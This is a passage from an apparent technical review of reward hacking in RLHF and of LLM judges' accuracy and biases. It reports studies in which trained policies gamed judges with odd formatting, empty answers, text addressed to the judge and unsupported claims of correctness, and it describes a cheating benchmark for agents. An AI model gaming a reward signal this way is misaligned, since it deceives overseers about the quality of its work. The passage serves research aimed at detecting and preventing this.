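Gao and colleagues' curves come from one family of models. Whether some better-built proxy could avoid the decline altogether is a mathematical question, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer almost entirely in the negative. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

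J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe if the robot must either clean a room or not, but becomes hackable if the robot can randomise its choices. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time scores lower on the proxy, at 0.4, but higher on the true reward, at 1.4.

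Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Finite sets of policies are an exception. The corrected statement of this exception in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set, provided the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. The exception offers little reassurance about language models, because they choose words at random and training adjusts their probabilities continuously.

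The theorem is severe because it uses a strict definition of hackability, under which one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation.

Geometry suggests why the true reward tends to rise before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) represents each policy by its visit counts. The policies together form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and every reward is a linear function on it. Steepest ascent on the proxy follows straight segments along the boundary and turns when it meets a new face.

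A two-dimensional example shows how such a turn can make the true reward start to fall. Suppose an agent has up to an hour to divide between polishing an answer and checking its facts. An hour of polishing is worth 1 point and an hour of checking is worth 3, but the proxy swaps these values. Starting from nothing, steepest ascent on the proxy adds three minutes of polishing for each minute of checking, until the hour is filled with 45 minutes of polishing and 15 of checking. By then the true reward has risen from 0 to 1.5. Now the proxy can rise only if polishing replaces checking. As it climbs from 2.5 to its maximum of 3, the true reward falls to 1.

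A KL penalty is supposed to stop the policy before it gets that far. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this probability is 1/t³. A policy that raises the frequency of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Because the policy has barely changed, its responses are on average no better than before, provided the gold reward itself is not heavy-tailed.

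With light-tailed errors, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), each of the two policies needs about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without bound. They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although no search could cover all possible texts.

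That leaves the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves unexplained, since independent, light-tailed errors should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, the overseer scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but scores mediocre ones sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses, so selecting for them eventually gains nothing.

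A judge that answers yes or no, or grades from 1 to 5, has a bounded score, which rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Its errors can still depend on quality, and the policies that Lyu and colleagues trained exploited judges of this kind.

### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model of selection. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of the responses admissible, each with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, each showing which of two responses has the higher gold reward. A base policy picks among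 the admissible responses without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. A second policy sees the comparisons and may depart from the base policy by at most K nats. Its average gain Δ over μ satisfies

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives two separate ceilings, and the lower one applies.

The first ceiling comes from the KL budget. Under the base policy, the chosen reward R is independent of the choice, so for any t > 0 the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much an average can differ between two distributions that are K nats apart. Applied to t(R − μ), it gives

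tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Of the 2M, about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt, and the policy cannot do better than to pick the best of them. If Z is the gain from that best response, or zero if none beats the average, then

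E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

because the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t as before gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This step does not depend on how anyone turns the comparisons into a reward model, so within the model a larger proxy cannot raise the ceiling.

With p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, 2pM is 200 and the ceiling is √(2 log 201) ≈ 3.3σ. With a million comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much labelling raises the best possible gain by just over a third. Reaching 5σ would take at least 13 million comparisons, and 6σ more than 3 billion.

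Aouad and colleagues also show that the achievable gain grows roughly as the bound does. They take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once, and pick the highest-ranked admissible response that the budget allows. For very large M and K, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound, even if the labels are noisy. The guarantee is weaker for smaller datasets, and with p = 0.01 it applies only with at least 80,000 comparisons, so the proof does not show that 10,000 comparisons can come close to 3.3σ.

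The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in the construction is each response's expected gold reward given all the labels, so the average proxy reward always equals the average gold reward, and optimising harder never lowers either. The decline must therefore come from the ways a trained reward model falls short of this ideal.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They also reweighted the sampled responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 97–99% of the variance in these peaks when the labels were noiseless. With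 noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it accounted for 95–96%.

The fit is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a linear fit in M explained only 57% of the variance, and a linear fit in √M explained 80%. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because log M explained 99.0% in the same setting without the square root and 99.2% with it. Statistical tests could not separate the two forms for the smallest proxy, although they favoured the square root for the larger ones with noiseless labels. The curves also have two free constants, so they test how the gain grows, not the height of the theoretical ceiling. Real gold rewards were somewhat skewed, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on an exact normal distribution.

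Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM), so each additional nat needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support at most 5.3 nats and a million support 9.9. A budget of 15 nats would need more than 160 million. These figures suit best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, which uses KL less efficiently.

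The model assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing their rewards. Retraining on comparisons of the current policy's responses breaks this assumption, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. It would probably help even within their model, because ranking 1,000 responses by comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, whereas a standard sorting method that uses earlier results to choose each pair needs fewer than 10,000. The model also makes the equally strong assumption that rewards are independent. A label on one response therefore gives no information about a similar one, but real reward models are useful because they generalise. Aouad and colleagues tested neither human preferences nor a policy in training.

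### Holding the optimiser back

Developers who cannot improve the overseer can still limit how far the policy moves, usually with a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, they found that the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably change the gold reward. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

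Early stopping is simpler but needs a way to tell when to stop, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. Aouad and colleagues located their peaks from the gold reward. A developer can do the same with a small set of trusted labels, far fewer than would be needed to score every training response. Karwowski and colleagues also give a stopping algorithm for steepest ascent, based on their geometric account.

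Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict where the policy may settle and leave open how far it may travel. They argue that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response makes the score collapse. Gradient regularisation steers training towards flatter ground by maximising

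average proxy reward − γ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the policy's expected proxy reward with respect to its weights, and γ sets the strength. Computing the gradient of the penalty exactly would be slow, so the algorithm takes a small step along ∇J, computes the gradient again and uses the difference.

The theoretical argument for this starts from the definition of a flat maximum, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change the reward. Under some smoothness conditions, the policy then rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, every such pair contains a scoring error, so having fewer of them removes one source of inaccuracy. In a summarisation experiment with a gold reward model, the proxy's error did fall when the gradient norm fell.

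Ackermann and colleagues compared the method against a KL penalty on open-ended chat requests and GSM8K arithmetic. A reward model scored the chat responses. For arithmetic, the reward came from either a 1.5-billion-parameter judge given the correct answer or a rule that checked the answer and its format. The chat figures are win rates against reference answers, and the arithmetic figures are accuracies.

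| Task, source of reward and policy size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, reward model, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Arithmetic, judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Arithmetic, judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Arithmetic, rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
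| Arithmetic, rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy learned to use odd formatting to get high grades from the judge, and its accuracy ended far below the starting 37.5%. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse and beat the KL penalty in every row of the results table. It added relatively little computation, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the weights.

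Training can also reach flatter regions less directly, by keeping the KL penalty but periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. This takes many more training steps than explicit gradient regularisation. On the summarisation task, these resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the penalty did not achieve the same, which suggests that the benefit comes from reaching flatter regions rather than from letting the policy move further from its original reference. Resets made no real difference for one of the four models tested.

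The theory assumes that responses vary continuously and that similar ones deserve similar rewards. Neither assumption fits arithmetic well, because one wrong digit makes an answer worthless. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that a proxy may have maxima that are flat but wrong. A judge that accepts a whole style of bad answer would have such a maximum, since small changes to the answer would not alter its score. They did not see this in their experiments, but if it occurred, gradient regularisation could steer the policy towards the error, and the low gradient norm could be mistaken for evidence that the proxy was accurate.

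Even where regularisation worked, the source of the reward mattered more. In arithmetic, the two policies reached 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge's reward and gradient regularisation, compared with 52.1% and 72.9% with the rule's reward and no regularisation.

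## How accurate judges are and what they need to be shown

Because the source of the reward matters so much, developers have good reason to check a judge's verdicts before training against them, usually by comparing them with people's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made LLM judges popular. It found that GPT-4 agreed with people on the better of two chatbot replies more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

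Many of the prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Agreeing with people about which reply to such a prompt is better does not show that a judge can recognise a correct answer. An agreement rate like 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two judges would agree by chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

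Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random while keeping its own overall rate of yes and no. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, provide counts for a worked example. They gave AI agents machine-learning tasks that offered a way to cheat, and two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided from the record of each run whether the agent had done so. In one task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% accuracy. Of 420 runs on this task, the Claude judge flagged 49 and the GPT judge 88, and they gave the same verdict on 363, or 86.4%. By chance alone, both would flag 2.44% of runs and both would clear 69.83%, which makes p_e 72.27%. Then

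κ = (0.8643 − 0.7227) / (1 − 0.7227) ≈ 0.51

The published value is 0.521, which is slightly higher because the judges could also answer "unclear". A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the Claude judge on about 88% of these runs, more often than the GPT judge did, but its κ would have been zero.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. Correcting for chance lowered every model's measured agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points.

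One drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. If half the outputs are bad, its kappa against the true labels is 0.80. If only 5% are bad, kappa drops to 0.43, although the judge is no worse. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of bad outputs the judge catches and the share of good outputs it accepts. It is 0.9 in both cases, and random guessing would score 0.5.

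People disagree with each other, so a judge shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with any one of them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares a judge's κ with the κ values of human annotators and treats the judge as human-like if its κ is within one standard deviation of their average. This test measures whether the judge agrees with people about as much as they agree with each other, but it doesn't establish that the judge is correct, because annotators can share the same errors.

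Some judges return a probability that an answer is correct. Such a judge is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bands by the judge's probability, and the error is the average gap between a band's mean probability and the share of its answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers in each band. But a calibrated judge may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. In Wang's experiment, a third of the untrained model's answers were right, so a judge that gave every answer a probability of one third would have been perfectly calibrated and useless. Calibration matters most when a developer has to set a threshold, as Yue and Vance did. It matters less for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the judge's ranking of the answers.

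### Harder tests

Later benchmarks tested judges against correctness instead of preferences. *JudgeBench* (2025), by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, pairs a correct response with an incorrect one for each of a set of difficult questions. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose correctly about 75% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how accurate current judges are, but the gap suggests that judging correctness draws on the same ability as solving the problem.

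RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, also used pairs of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly requires the model to pick the best of four, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. Part of that drop comes from the format, because guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that fell from 90% to 70% would go from 80% to 60% of the way between chance and a perfect score.

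### Position, length, style and self-preference

When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two replies, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The common remedy is to run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Norman and colleagues found severe position bias in some judges whose verdicts otherwise look stable. A judge that always prefers the first reply gives the same verdict each time the replies come in the same order, so high repeatability can hide the bias.

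Judges' bias towards longer replies has shrunk. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded replies by adding reworded copies of list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Norman and colleagues later measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 models they tested, compared with effects of 20–40% reported in 2023. However, they measured average bias on ordinary replies, which is a milder test than deliberate padding, so padding might still sway newer judges.

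Style can outweigh correctness in reward models' judgements. *RM-Bench* (2024), by Liu, Yao and colleagues, tested reward models on pairs where the wrong response had the more attractive style. The best models averaged 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The evidence that judges favour their own outputs is weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, but they had too little data to be sure of the cause. Prasad and colleagues tested whether two judges were lenient towards agents from their own model families. They compared the difference between the judges on agents from each judge's family with the difference on agents from neither family. The estimated effects were −0.8 points for the Claude judge and +2.5 for the GPT judge, and both intervals included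 zero. Their agents submitted code and scores, which may offer fewer stylistic cues than chat replies. Bavaresco (2025) suggests that studies of judges reach conflicting conclusions partly because each tends to use only a few datasets and models.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge without these biases would still not know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measures how much that matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular accounting standard. The study added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. Human experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models, and five of those models, acting as judges, graded the same responses.

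Without a reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges had answered correctly. Letting a judge write its own reference did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses to questions it could not answer, using its own answers as references, its agreement with the experts was only κ = 0.16. An expert's reference raised agreement for every judge. With one, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 could grade better than the much stronger GPT-4o did without one.

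Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference answer on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The judges' agreement with experts (κ) was 0.69 when they saw an expert's answer, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.46 with no reference. The difference between the first two figures could be noise, so a correct reference apparently does not have to come from a person. When the researchers edited the experts' answers to make them wrong, κ fell to 0.21, far below the result with no reference. Faulty references also occur in practice, since 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

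These results qualify Zhou's claim that a judge without a reference can assess only whether an answer looks correct. A judge that can solve the problem can use its own solution as a reference. Today's models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not, so they can probably judge more answers without being given a reference. Judging without one remains difficult on harder questions, including those on which the overseen system is more capable than its judge.

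### Two judges that agree

When no reference exists, developers often ask a second judge and take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Prasad and colleagues did this and also compared some of the verdicts with people's. Their Claude and GPT judges agreed on 93.6% of the study's 1,258 runs (κ = 0.872). A third judge, GLM-5.2, whose model family had supplied none of the agents, agreed with the other two on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs.

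A check against human verdicts was less reassuring. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 of these, mainly on difficult runs and especially on those where the two judges had disagreed. They removed the unclear cases, and each judge matched the human verdict on 19 of the remaining 25. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 annotated runs, and their shared verdict matched the human one on 18 of them, or 78%. With so few cases, a 95% interval for that share is about 58% to 90%.

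These figures show that a second judge's agreement added little assurance on hard cases, as one would expect if judges share errors. They do not measure how accurate the judges were on ordinary runs, because nobody drew a random sample for human review. The judges also had evidence that an overseer usually lacks, since the record they read included each solution's score on hidden data, where the shortcut no longer worked. Even so, κ was only 0.521 on the coin-flip task, compared with 0.887 and 0.941 on the two tasks with a clear shortcut. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different thresholds for what counted as noise. A more capable judge would not settle this, because it is a question of definition.

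### Showing the judge the source

A judge might need to see more than a reference answer. In a preprint of October 2026, Kumar and colleagues, three staff members of the company Hosho, systematically varied what else the judge saw. They gave the same judge the same output twice, once alone or with only the question, and once with the source documents or instructions that the output was supposed to adhere to. They describe the first condition, in Ashby's terms, as error control.

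The cleanest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Showing a judge the document therefore improved accuracy far more than paying for a more expensive judge.

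Showing the judge the source article reduced false alarms on news summaries. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and missed slightly more of the errors. Showing the source made almost no difference on long documents, where the judge apparently could not make use of the text. In two tests of translation out of English, the share of errors the judge found was 7 to 11 points lower when it saw the original.

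Adding a human-written reference summary to the article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged correct sentences whose content was missing from the reference. On questions with a single right answer, the reference helped, as Krumdick and colleagues had also found. It raised balanced accuracy to 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the source text. A reference therefore suits tasks with one acceptable answer but can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable.

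Other material that looked relevant could also make the judge less accurate. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when given a document for a different question, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one. In another test, removing the user's question improved balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject answers that differed, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

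When a judge saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring a numbered citation for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but also reduced errors found by half a point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on long summaries, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

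A smaller model could sometimes replace a large language model as the overseer. Kumar and colleagues built an overseer from a small model that only checks whether one sentence follows from another, and linked the model's results into a graph of claims and evidence. On answers that stayed close to their source, this overseer found 92.7% of the errors with 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 91.5% and 7.5 for the large language model. On summaries that paraphrased their source, it was barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522.

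Some results depend on the rule for matching a judge's complaints to the errors that people marked. On one set of answers, showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91% under a generous rule. Under a strict rule, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The comparison on 1,100 claims is stronger evidence because it doesn't require this matching.

### Acting on the judge's reports

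Kumar and colleagues then gave the judge's reports to the model that wrote the output and let it revise. A program or an answer key scored the revisions, so no judge graded its own advice. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Feedback to the model | Instructions: constraints met | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
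|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source or task | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the source or task | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Failures identified by the program or key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction-following test, a model repaired 90 constraints and broke 331 when it followed the uninformed judge's reports, but repaired 98 and broke only 56 when told just to revise. The judge had wrongly flagged over half of the 331 broken constraints, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the damage grew with repetition, and the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

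The drop from 84% to 70% comes from an unusually harsh test in which the judge saw only the response, without the user's request. Kumar and colleagues later ran a more realistic version where the judge saw the request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The drop was still 8 points, on responses where a plain instruction to revise produced a gain of about 6.

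Revision can do damage even without a judge. In the arithmetic column, the model turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones when told only to revise. A model can check an instruction such as "use no commas" by rereading its response, but rereading a finished sum gives it no new information. Kumar and colleagues think that the unexplained request to revise pushed the model to change correct answers.

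Showing a judge the material did not guarantee useful reports either. Even when the Gemini judge was shown the arithmetic problem, only about 20% of its complaints were correct, and its feedback left accuracy slightly below the starting point. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same material, improved results on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. Without the material, feedback from both judges made results worse.

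Cybernetics, the theory behind the study, has a mixed record. Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, and they tested 81. Of these, 50 went in the predicted direction, 18 went the opposite way and 13 showed no effect. The numerical bar set in advance was met by 32. Every attempt to predict the result for a single item from an information-theoretic quantity failed. The theory predicted directions better than sizes, and its successes were mostly broad contrasts, such as the gap between judges with and without the source. Outsiders cannot verify that the predictions came first, because the record was in a private repository without an independent timestamp.

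### From benchmark score to reward

A judge that scores well on a benchmark might still make a poor reward. Even between benchmarks, rankings do not carry over reliably. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and some moved by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Krumdick and colleagues tested whether the five best reward models on the original RewardBench could pick the correct one of two responses to financial and mathematical questions. Some did no better than formulas that count the words a response shares with an expert's answer. The formulas had an advantage because the reward models were not given that answer, but the result still shows that a high rank on general preferences can reveal little about how well a model judges correctness in a specialised field.

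Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict their performance in best-of-n sampling and PPO training. The scores closely tracked best-of-n results, as expected, because the benchmark task of picking the best of four responses is itself best-of-n with n equal to four. In PPO training, however, a high-scoring reward model could still produce a weak policy if the reward model and policy came from different base models.

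Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for such failures in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks responses, but a policy-gradient algorithm also needs the scores to differ noticeably among the responses the policy writes. Suppose one reward model ranks four responses perfectly but scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, while another swaps the middle two and spreads its scores from 0 to 1. The first is more accurate, but a plain policy-gradient algorithm can learn almost nothing from it. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. They also show that the same reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another, because the spread of scores depends on the responses each policy tends to produce.

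GRPO partly removes this problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which would scale the first model's tiny differences up to a normal size. However, it would scale up random noise in the scores by just as much.

A benchmark also tests a judge on a fixed set of responses. In Wang's experiment, the larger judge was still better than the smaller one late in training, but its error rate before training did not indicate how much that rate would rise.

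## How training finds and exploits a judge's errors

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the policy already produces it and the judge already rewards it. A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never writes an answer that triggers it, and bad behaviour in the policy tends to fade if the judge always rejects it. A judge's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to what happens in training because it doesn't account for which answers the policy writes.

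In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using a program that compared each answer with a key. The program almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because they were in an unexpected format. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second judge, the policy's average score on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone. They then fine-tuned the judge for this task. It now recognised 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, which it had not done with the less accurate original, and its score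 peaked at only 55.6%.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues explain such cases with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow some flawed pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as correct. The product of all three is the expected number of rewarded answers that follow the pattern at each step.

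Suppose the policy writes 256 answers a step. One pattern makes up 2% of them and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 rewarded answers a step. Another makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives about 1.2. The judge is much worse at rejecting the second pattern, but the first is rewarded nearly three times as often, so training should amplify the first. These numbers are close to those of an actual run, in which both patterns were unsupported claims that the answer was correct, and the policy began to exploit the first at step 60.

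Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 14 kinds of empty answer, ranging from stray punctuation and gibberish to text addressed to the judge, and found only 19 examples. Because these were too few to test the idea, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with flawed patterns. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. This changed how often the policy produced each pattern without changing the judges' false-positive rates. The researchers recorded each exposure before training, then ran GRPO for 300 steps with a judge as the only source of reward.

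Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. A run counted as exploited if accepted wrong answers of one pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations. The first pattern to meet this threshold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

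Over the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure separated the exploited patterns from the rest with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. The judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than chance. A judge has only one accuracy, so accuracy cannot rank the patterns within a run, and the more accurate judges tended to have more of their patterns exploited. The false-positive rate did almost as well as exposure, so an audit of the judge alone is largely enough to identify the patterns at risk. Measuring exposure as well mainly helps predict which of them the policy will exploit first.

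Lyu and colleagues tested this more sharply in six further runs. In each run they seeded only two patterns, in 3–3.8% of the examples, and chose the pair so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. The pattern that exposure predicted won in all six runs.

The study also included the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% and the original judge 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the empty patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. When training started from the same three policies on hard problems, it exploited the fine-tuned judge every time and the original once.

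Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation starts. The fitted curve puts the onset at about step 281 / exposure^1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 began to be exploited within 300 steps. Before seeding, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns was below 0.03 even for a judge that accepted everything, and at that level the formula gives an onset after more than 10,000 steps. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and a rare pattern may disappear before the policy learns it. Still, a short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a much longer run would also be free of it.

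### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the untrained policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard set alone, and it never exploited the judge on the easy set alone. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare.

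GRPO pushes hardest towards rare accepted answers, which offers an explanation. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so each accepted answer receives the advantage

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. This made each acceptance worth 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so an accepted empty answer had about 2.6 times as much effect on a hard problem as on an easy one.

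Rejections also affect whether training reinforces a pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate a, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)). For a pattern with a = 0.61, this is 0.98 when q is 0.21 but −0.06 when q is 0.64. On the easy problems, training would slightly discourage the pattern despite its many rewards, because the judge accepts it less often than the policy's usual answers. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this quantity by propensity, and the product separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, with an AUC of 0.993.

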